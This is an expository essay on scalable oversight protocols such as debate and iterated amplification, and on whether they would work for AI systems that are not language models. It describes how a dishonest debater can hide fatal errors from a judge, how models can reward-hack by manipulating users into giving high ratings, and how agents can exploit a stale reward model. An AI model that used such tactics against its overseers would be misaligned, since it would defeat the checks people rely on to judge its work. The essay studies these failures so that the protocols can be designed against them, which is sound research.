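# Debate, amplification and other oversight protocols: would they work on AI that is not a language model?

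## What debate, amplification and related protocols ask of a model

Researchers at OpenAI published debate and iterated amplification in 2018. Both are oversight protocols, procedures that turn a weaker supervisor's judgments into a training signal for a stronger model. They address scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to an AI system whose work its supervisors cannot fully check.

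Most recent experiments on these protocols use language models, which are neural networks that produce text. These models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, a first phase in which they learn from a large body of mostly human writing. The protocols are older than the models that made them practical. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) named debate in natural language as their eventual goal, but they judged the dialogue systems of the time to be far below human performance. The protocols need more than a model that can learn from feedback and a person who can judge, which are the only requirements on paper, so they may not work as well on whatever kind of AI comes after language models.

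### The supervision problem

Developers can only train a model if they have a way to score or correct its answers. In the board game Go, a program can count the points. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can demonstrate the task or judge the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system, a task for which these usual training signals are not available.

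The transit question offers neither. The developers could train the model to imitate human judgments about transit, but those may be far from the best available. They could train it on how real transit systems turn out, but each data point takes about ten years. That leaves proxies, such as how satisfied users say they are. Such a proxy is easy to collect and usually tracks what the city wants, until a model optimises hard for it. Christiano and colleagues warn that it may then be easier for the model to manipulate users into giving high ratings than to serve them well. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal without doing the intended task.

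The planner here does not have to be a language model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the problem just as generally, as getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system it supervises.

### The debate game

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or another model, and the judge's verdict determines their reward. Irving and colleagues describe the game as follows.

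1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One side's gain is the other side's loss, so training pushes each debater towards whatever makes the judge more likely to choose it.

The judge follows an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Both debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, which is how the strongest Go programs learned. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, users need only the answer from step 2 and can skip the argument.

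Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

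A debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments. The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from that line only because strong opponents chose it, and each had good reason to use a better objection if there was one. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. They treat whether the claim is true in a particular setting as an empirical question. Where it is true, they expect honesty to win at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They supported the claim with a complexity theorem about idealised debaters and a small experiment with images of handwritten digits.

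Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. The comparison isolates the effect of adding an opponent. Consultancy is also closer to ordinary use, because a user typically reviews a single model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification uses helpers instead of an opponent. A person, H, answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current model, X. This team is called Amplify(H, X), and X learns to imitate the team's answers. Four processes run at the same time.

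1. H takes a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and gets an answer to it from a copy of X. After a fixed number of such exchanges H gives a final answer. The developers record every decision H made.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions than a person would have time for.
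4. X learns from the resulting pairs of questions and answers to give directly the answer that the team needed several steps to reach.

At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone, and X learns only the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then break slightly harder questions into simple ones and rely on X's answers to those. X learns the team's answers to the harder questions too, so the range of questions it can handle grows. The team stays a little ahead of X, and X keeps learning from it. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

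For the transit designs, H might ask which one is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. H could then split the question about usefulness into how well each design serves particular routes and groups of users, how much capacity it has and how often it would break down. Somebody must also decide how to weigh construction noise against shorter waiting times, and there is no outside standard for doing so. The goal of the training is defined only by how H combines the answers, and the hope is that X learns H's value judgments along with the skill.

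The loop's main requirement is that H and several copies of X do better together than one copy does alone. The margin can be small, since X can still learn from ten copies that outperform a single copy by ten per cent.

Irving and colleagues regard debate and amplification as roughly equivalent, and came upon debate while trying to understand amplification. In practice, the two differ in who finds the weak point in an answer. In amplification, H has to think of the right subquestion, while in debate a strong opponent looks for the weak point. Having an opponent search helps when there are very many places to look. For example, a judge who can compare two destinations can settle the vacation question after two statements, whereas amplification has to work through a tree of comparisons whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

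*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains helper models to assist people in evaluating the next, stronger model. For instance, someone training a model to write fantasy novels could use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, all of which are easier than writing the book.

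Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the work, while outcome supervision gives it only on the result. In an example from the research organisation Ought (2022), outcome supervision of a business adviser rewards decisions that later make money, and process supervision rewards decisions that look sound beforehand to a person with good AI tools for evaluating them.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor, as Burns and colleagues found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the puzzle as how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%.

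### The claim that internals do not matter

Neither loop specifies how the model is built, and their designers saw this as a strength. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both 2018 papers, had argued in 2016 that existing alignment proposals had "only weak dependencies" on details such as architecture and optimisation strategy, so researchers could start work before they knew what powerful AI would look like. He allowed that these details might become critically important later.

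Christiano's argument was about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that developers build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The details he set aside were choices still open within a known family of methods. He made a weaker claim about AGI that does need new ideas. He said it would very likely share important features with the familiar kind, because its builders would keep using many of the same techniques.

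Christiano was more guarded in August 2019, when AI Impacts, a research group, asked him what would happen to iterated amplification if AGI came by another route. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he explained that his work concerned systems that search over many possible policies for one that performs well. Without such a search, the solution might be "totally useless", or it might share subproblems with whatever people then needed. He leaned towards shared subproblems, but doubted that the eventual algorithm would resemble anything he could write down at the time.

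Amplification alternates between a resource-intensive step, in which the team answers a question, and a distillation step, in which the model absorbs the result. In the same conversation, Christiano said he normally pictured distillation as machine learning on a reward that the overseer defines. He could also imagine an overseer randomly checking samples of work by an agent that simply wanted money, and paying it accordingly. So the framework needs something that changes its behaviour in response to the overseer's judgment, but that may not have to be a neural network.

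The 2018 papers are in the same position. Irving and colleagues emphasise that debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents", which they say matters commercially because a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones. They point to the networks in DeepMind's Go programs, whose design has nothing to do with the tree of possible moves even though the training procedure searches that tree. Developers are therefore free to choose the design, but this doesn't establish that every design would learn to debate well.

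Leike and colleagues likewise write that most of their approach does not inherently rely on deep neural networks, though they say it relies heavily on reinforcement learning, the method of training a model through rewards. In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues remark that on realistic tasks a good imitation of H might require a high-quality language model. That requirement would apply to the stand-in H′ and not to X, so a successor system could perhaps learn from a team in which a language model still stands in for the human.

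*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a more recent plan from Google DeepMind, explicitly assumes that the current way of building frontier AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. It argues for "amplified oversight", its name for this kind of work, on the grounds that learning and search will be key components of future systems and need an accurate signal of whether an action is good or bad. This claim is narrower than saying that the protocols don't depend on anything inside the model, and it seems to be the version worth testing.

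### What a successor might change

A successor paradigm is a way of building AI that replaces today's pretrained, text-producing language models. Four of the possible changes would directly affect oversight, though they might not all happen together.

The new systems might output motor commands, molecules or moves in a simulation instead of text. Debate allows for this in principle. Irving and colleagues treat a game of Go as a debate in which the moves are the statements and even a novice can tell who won. The novice can tell because the rules of Go fix a score, but no such rule exists for transit plans.

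They might also skip pretraining on human writing and learn instead from their own experience in simulated or physical environments. Such a system could become very capable without acquiring the distinctions people use when they argue.

Many current models produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Their successors might instead use latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal vectors. Process supervision would then have no written steps to grade. Debate would be less affected, because its judge rules on what the debaters assert and doesn't need to see their private reasoning. Irving and colleagues also suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, if not to refute.

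Finally, the model might keep learning after deployment. In the 2018 designs, training ends at some point, and the model then answers without further arguments or supervision from H. If it keeps learning from its work, the earlier verdicts no longer apply to the system in use, and the supervisors have to keep running the protocol. Leike and colleagues mention a small-scale precedent in which agents learned to exploit a reward model that had stopped receiving human feedback.

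### Five requirements

These protocols need a trainable model and a person who can judge, which is shorthand for five requirements. Their success with language models is evidence that they would work on a successor only to the extent that the successor would also meet those requirements.

Training has to bring the model close to the game's best play, because even if honesty is the winning strategy, the debaters still have to find it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees stable convergence, and they describe a cycle that could prevent it. Once both debaters become honest, they forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starts lying and wins. They also leave open whether nearly optimal play is nearly honest. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory assumed debaters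 who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters must learn this from one verdict at a time. They construct cases in which adversarial debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

A judge also has to be able to follow the output. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one lemma and then to a single inference, whose logic the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this kind of checking uncomfortable, and they are not sure that people are good at it. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements in a debate of a hundred but lose track of the whole.

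The model and its judge must also share concepts, because a judge may read every word of an argument and still not understand it if it depends on an idea people do not have. If the debaters can apply the idea by a mechanical procedure, the judge can check the procedure. Much human reasoning has no such procedure behind it, and Irving and colleagues call debates about such questions challenging. Leike and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned concepts such as fairness or cooperation while becoming competent might need little further teaching about what its users want, but that one without human-like biases in how it learns may solve its tasks in surprising or undesirable ways. Pretraining on human writing more plausibly helps with shared concepts than with the other four requirements.

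The opponents have to be evenly matched, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play mostly ensures this on any architecture, because both debaters run on the same weights, but their roles still differ. One speaks first, and in some versions one proposes while the other criticises. In early runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models that learn from an AI judge's feedback, the critic soon dominated by writing at great length, which the judge tended to favour. Amplification similarly requires H to be able to think of questions that would catch a wrong answer from X.

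Debate then depends on a competent judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, which humans may or may not reach. Even a judge who reaches the right verdict can be misled. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the framing of truthful evidence can shape how the judge interprets it, and proofs about correct verdicts do not cover that effect.

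A single wrong verdict by the judge may also lead the learner to make several mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* times *k*. In standard online learning, the corresponding total is about *k*, plus terms that grow more slowly. This is a worst case, and human judges with ordinary questions may do much better, but it means that the effects of a judge's occasional errors don't necessarily average out.

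A judge's competence also depends on the system it is judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises earlier measurements in which debate did best of four oversight games at a fixed gap in strength, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. In many experiments, the judge is also a language model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that its judge and the model under training have similar architectures and training data, and that a wider gap could lead to qualitatively different failures. It reasonably adds that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the experiments more like actual practice. They would lose that resemblance if the paradigm changed between two generations.

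## What the proofs about debate assume about the debaters

The strongest support for the idea that debate works regardless of a model's internals comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. A proof about debate describes two players, a judge with limited time and the rules of a game, and makes no assumptions about neural networks or training data. If the proof shows that honesty wins, the result holds for any players that fit the description, including systems that nobody has built yet. Whether it applies to a successor to language models therefore depends on how much the description requires.

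### How each statement adds power

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have no such limit and can compute anything.

Without debaters, H has to answer the question *q* by itself. The problems it can settle form the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If Alice supplies a hint, *x*, H only has to check it, and the problems it can settle form the class NP. For example, filling in a very large sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished grid is quick. Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, where people provide the answers, and NP to reinforcement learning, where people only score what the model produces.

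Bob then replies with a statement, *y*. Alice wins if she can find an *x* for which H returns true whatever *y* Bob chooses. "Alaska is the best destination" is a claim of this type, because it means no other destination beats Alaska. Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the formula.

| Statements in the debate | What the verdict settles | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
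| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A fixed number, n | n alternating quantifiers | Level n of the hierarchy |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Polynomially many alternating quantifiers | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a turn limit and running a physics simulation for an exponential number of steps. Debate reaches all of PSPACE because, by a textbook theorem, every problem in the class has an equivalent formula of the kind in the last row. Alice chooses the values after each "there is" and Bob chooses those after each "for every". If both play their best, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. The result for debate still holds if the judge can follow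 only a few consecutive statements at a time.

Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", and they don't expect any practical learning method to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge's limited time need not restrict what they can supervise. The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Counting primes with a judge who can check one number

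Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong.

1. Alice claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob picks the second half, which has only two.
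2. She claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16, where 13 is the only prime.
3. She claims one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob picks the second pair.
4. She claims that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob picks 15.

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and rules against Alice. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but at every step her two counts must add up to the false count she is defending, so at least one of them is false. The judge has done four additions and tested one number. A debate about the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would need only a hundred halvings, although no computer could test all those numbers one by one.

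The same method can settle a dispute about a long simulation. Alice gives the final state and the state at the halfway point, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they continue until they disagree about a single time step. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step is partly random, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical agents could learn the resulting game. This limitation would matter more for a successor that plans by simulating traffic or weather than for one that answers questions about documents.

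### Why amplification reaches the same class

PSPACE can also be defined as the set of problems that a recursive procedure of polynomial depth can solve. Iterated amplification is such a procedure. To count the primes up to 16, for example, H would ask how many there are in each half of the range and add the two answers. The copies of the model that answer would have learned from teams that split those questions further.

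Beth Barnes explained on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that each round of training adds a level to this recursion. Debate gives feedback on the whole game and amplification gives it at each step, though Irving and colleagues think this difference can be adjusted. Both methods assume that someone can break the question into parts whose answers settle it.

### A false step that nobody can find

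Bob had a harder task in the prime-counting debate than the judge. To know which half was wrong, he had to count the primes himself. He can do this in the theorem because it assumes he has unlimited computing power, but a real Bob would be about as limited as Alice.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but then found the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

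The standard example, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) recounts, is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes, but Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of *x*. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can quickly prove that *x* is not prime, using a test that doesn't reveal a factor. But to say which claim is false, he would have to find the factor, and no known method for ordinary computers can do this in a reasonable time for primes this large. Alice may not know which claim is false either. If Bob guesses, he will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

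The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists there must be an error, since Bob could say that about any argument, including a sound one. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and in the summary that TYPE III AUDIO recorded for an alignment course, they wrote that the problem might be an important quantitative limitation for amplification as well as debate.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

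In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that debate can work between computationally limited debaters on a narrower set of problems. They required that the honest debater be able to win without much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and that the number of human judgments stay constant however long the computation is. For example, a person could give training feedback on a whole legal contract after seeing a small number of sentences, and would not need to see more for a longer contract. The researchers also extended the result to human judgments that vary at random, and checked the main theorem for that case with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

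The computation has to consist of steps that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version of the computation may be far longer than the version an AI system can judge, and may even be too long for the system to write out. The debaters would then need to use the short version as a guide while they break the long one into simpler and simpler questions and follow only one path. That brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

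*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three researchers, addresses recursive arguments. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The protocol relies on computational indistinguishability, a concept from cryptography that applies when no feasible computation can tell two things apart. If Alice has hidden the error so well that she can't find it herself, she also can't show where Bob's probabilities are wrong. Small errors in those probabilities remain, so the protocol requires the argument to be stable, meaning that such errors must not change its conclusion.

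Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, identify two ways in which this guarantee is weaker than earlier ones. It holds on average over a set of questions, so debaters that maximise their win rate could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For every dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a strategy that beats it, but his strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways.

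### Restricting Alice to arguments that tolerate errors

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a protocol in October 2026 that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In their example, an AI system has carried out a social science study and claims that one of the study's statistical assumptions is justified. Suppose the field has 99 papers, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the correct ones support it.

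If Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers support it, and most do not, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about one chance in four of finding a false claim. If she claims that only 50 support it, a single false claim could reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in fifty. The protocol lets him object instead that the argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately.

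Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A sensitive block is any set of Alice's answers to her sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if they were all flipped together. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With 50 supporting papers, ρ is 50.

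Bob also uses these weights to choose which of Alice's answers to challenge, picking each with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate continues on that sub-claim for *d* levels, until a person judges a single claim directly. Each debate thus has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a lie, and the developers can raise that chance by repeating the debate. With three levels, 99 parts per claim and a ρ of 4, exposing a lie takes on the order of 64 debates, whereas the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom.

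Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are much easier to train towards than a Stackelberg equilibrium, though this claim needs experimental support.

Li and colleagues also prove that work of order ρᵈ is unavoidable if the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them, which is why they call the protocol instance-optimal. Some classical proof systems need less work because they use the internal details of the judging procedure. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment, because they would have to read the code that implements it.

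This deals with obfuscated arguments by ruling out the arguments that allow them. The claim about the million ranges holds only if every range is free of factors, so ρ is a million and Alice loses at once. An honest Alice would also lose if her only argument for a true claim were fragile. The prime count is fragile in the same way. If Bob had to pick halves at random, he would reach the false claim about 15 in only one of sixteen debates, which is no better than testing numbers at random.

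An opponent may be unnecessary if an argument tolerates errors well enough. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi prove results for a single AI system that convinces a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, one of these covers computations whose result still holds when a small fraction of the human judgments they use are wrong. However, the whole computation has to be specified at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice choose how to divide each claim as the debate goes on.

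### A model in which truthful debaters mislead the judge

Debate can fail even if neither debater can lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about some quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know the whole list. They each give an answer, then take turns revealing features, with N turns each. The judge updates correctly on the revealed values but doesn't account for the debaters' strategic choice of which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief gets the higher score.

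Kovařík and Carey worked out which answers the debaters would give at a Nash equilibrium. If the question depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows. They also describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

Some questions are unfair because one side has much more to prove. Suppose a claim is true only if 20 particular features all equal 1, each feature is as likely to be 0 as 1, and each debater has ten turns. Alice, arguing for the claim, uses her turns to reveal ten of the 20, and Bob uses his on irrelevant features. The judge still considers each of the other ten equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so puts the probability of the claim at one in 1,024, even though it is true.

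Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, a judge who knows all but one of them has learned nothing about the answer. Unless one debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone, the best answer for both is "one half", which is always wrong. If features equal to 1 are rare, the judge behaves even worse, becoming confident after each statement and changing sides after the next.

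A dishonest debater can also stall. Bob reveals an unlikely problem that makes Alice's answer look hopeless, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. He can repeat this until she runs out of turns, or choose problems that take several facts to solve.

Debate works better when each piece of evidence bears on the question independently, as the pros and cons of buying a particular car roughly do. Both debaters then present their strongest evidence, the order doesn't matter, and there is one optimal answer. The remaining error depends on the difference between the evidence each side had no time to present. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers makes a large difference to the result, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Trainers could check this without knowing the right answer.

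Irving and colleagues had proposed another safeguard for questions that take too long to settle. The judge would reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. In a game of Go, Alice could claim that nobody can force a win within 100 moves, and then try to hold out for 100 moves against Bob. This helps only if the debaters don't overuse it, and trainers might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but didn't.

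The pessimistic results depend partly on how little the debaters can say. In feature debate, they can reveal individual facts but can't make a claim about many facts at once. In the prime-counting debate, Alice had to commit to a number for half the range, which gave Bob something to attack. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims and commitments are critical to debate's success. So an AI from a successor paradigm would need a way to make them, not necessarily in English, that its judges understood. If it could offer only moves or raw measurements, it would probably be as limited as the debaters in feature debate.

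### What a different kind of model would have to do

None of these proofs requires the debaters to have a particular architecture. Li and colleagues model the debaters as Turing machines, a standard mathematical description of any computer program, and Kovařík and Carey allow the debaters' language to be any set of symbols. A robot controller or a system that designs molecules would meet these definitions as well as a language model does.

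The conditions on what the debater can do are harder to meet. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice is certain to win only if she can break the question down suitably at every level and answer each part correctly in a reasonable time. All parties must agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers that a person can check, and a person must be able to answer the smallest parts. A system could be excellent at choosing molecules without being able to do any of this, for instance if it scores each molecule in one pass through a network and has never learned to justify the score.

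Language models may have an advantage in debate that the proofs don't show, because they learn from text in which people break arguments into steps. They are therefore likely to break their own arguments into steps that people can follow. A system that hasn't learned from such text might need far more steps to make its argument one that people can follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how such an argument can become too long to produce.

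The proofs also assume that the debaters play well, and none of them shows that training would achieve this.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a paper from September 2026, shows that some of these conditions can be dropped, though with drawbacks. It aims for "verifiability without transparency", in which a person decides whether to accept a claim by checking details, without looking inside the model. The protocol has no second debater. Each check that the model passes multiplies the evidence for its claim by 1/(1 − *c*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* is a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, so the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*.

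This guarantee holds whatever strategy the model uses, so it does not require honesty or equilibrium play. The title refers to large language models (LLMs), but the proof holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and any hidden internal state. The model's cooperation matters only for true claims, which may be rejected if its replies are inadequate.

The added conditions concern the task and the person. *q* has to come from the structure of the task, such as a random choice from a complete list of requirements. *c* has to hold even if the model presents accurate information in a way that makes the person more likely to make mistakes. The paper includes no experiments with human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people could meet the condition on *c*.

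Fragile claims take many checks here too. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and a faulty schedule might violate only one of them. If a person checks requirements at random, gets 90% of the checks right and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule, the schedule has to pass more than 300 checks. The product of two matrices is easier to check, because a simple random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Under the error rates the paper assumes, five such tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who redoes the whole multiplication.

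The method applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes preferences, creative work and contested judgments. It could check whether a transit plan stays within its budget, but it couldn't settle how much construction noise is worth accepting for shorter waiting times. The debate proofs can cover that second question, but only because they define the right answer as the person's judgment.

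## Debate and amplification experiments without language models

The proofs do not show whether a real system would play well in front of a real judge. The 2018 papers that proposed debate and amplification also reported the first experiments on them. These experiments used images and symbolic puzzles, which were simpler to work with than language. None of the systems had learned from human writing, so the experiments offer some evidence about how the protocols would work on AI that is not a language model.

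### A debate about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues held their debates over MNIST, a standard collection of images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Both debaters see the whole image, while the judge at first sees nothing. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing a single pixel until the judge has four or six, and the judge then decides which digit fits those pixels better. Researchers call this kind of set-up information asymmetry, because the debaters see a source that the judge cannot. It stands in for the case researchers ultimately care about, where the debaters are more capable than the judge.

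The judge was a small convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition. Irving and colleagues trained it beforehand on labelled images of digits, showing it only a few randomly chosen pixels of each. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four. They then froze it, because training it during the debates would have required the correct answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

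The debaters were search programs, not neural networks, and they did not learn. They chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations and concentrates on the ones that turn out best. The search ran 10,000 trials per move and scored the outcomes with the judge itself, so both sides could check how the judge would react to any set of pixels they considered. The experiment therefore tested whether the honest debater wins when both sides play very well, but not whether training would get them to that level.

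The table shows how often the judge reached the right verdict, averaged over which debater moved first.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit before the first pixel is revealed. If the image is a 7 and the liar has claimed that it is a 1, the honest debater can look for the pixels that best separate the two, such as those at the left end of the top bar. A liar who hasn't committed can drop the 1 when such a pixel appears and steer the judge towards another wrong digit. The same rule trapped Alice in the prime-counting debate.

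The two debate columns also measure slightly different things. The judge chooses among ten digits both when the pixels are random and when the liar is free to change the lie. Between these two conditions, debate added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. When the liar commits, the judge compares only two digits at a time. To compensate, Irving and colleagues played nine games per image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any lie succeeded. But the honest debater still had the advantage of choosing new pixels against each lie.

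Moving second helped too, because the second player can ignore the opening move and use any strategy that would have won moving first. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when moving second and only 51.0% when moving first, hardly better than showing the judge random pixels. Commitment cut this gap to about three points.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the image showed an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit itself, never the background. Much of a 5 lies where an 8 would also have ink, and the rule prevented the obvious rebuttal, which is to show the gap where the 8 would have had another stroke. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no such clear pattern, so it would have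 been hard to predict the weakness that the liars found from its overall accuracy. Anyone designing debates for a system that outputs something other than text would have to decide what counts as a statement, and could easily create a similar blind spot.

A liar in this game could pick misleading pixels but could not change them. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if revealed evidence "cannot be a lie", because debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. The pixels met this condition automatically. Sensor readings or simulation results that a system reports itself might not, and its developers would then have to protect those records some other way. The experiment also had no human judge. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could debate in words about a photograph, but had only tried it informally at that point.

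### Go as a debate with a perfect judge

The debaters in the digit experiment chose their moves by search, without any training. To argue that training could produce strong debaters, Irving and colleagues pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

Suppose AlphaZero recommends a move in Go. Only a player of about the same strength could tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can respond with the best reply it can find, and the two copies can play on until the game ends, when even a beginner can count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. They say this gives them confidence that debate can reach superhuman performance.

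AlphaZero shows that self-play can find excellent moves without language. This is direct evidence that a system unlike a language model can meet the first of the five requirements, which is that training brings it close to the game's best play. It provides no evidence about the requirements that concern the judge, because the rules of Go determine the winner and there is no judge who could misunderstand a move or be persuaded by a bad one.

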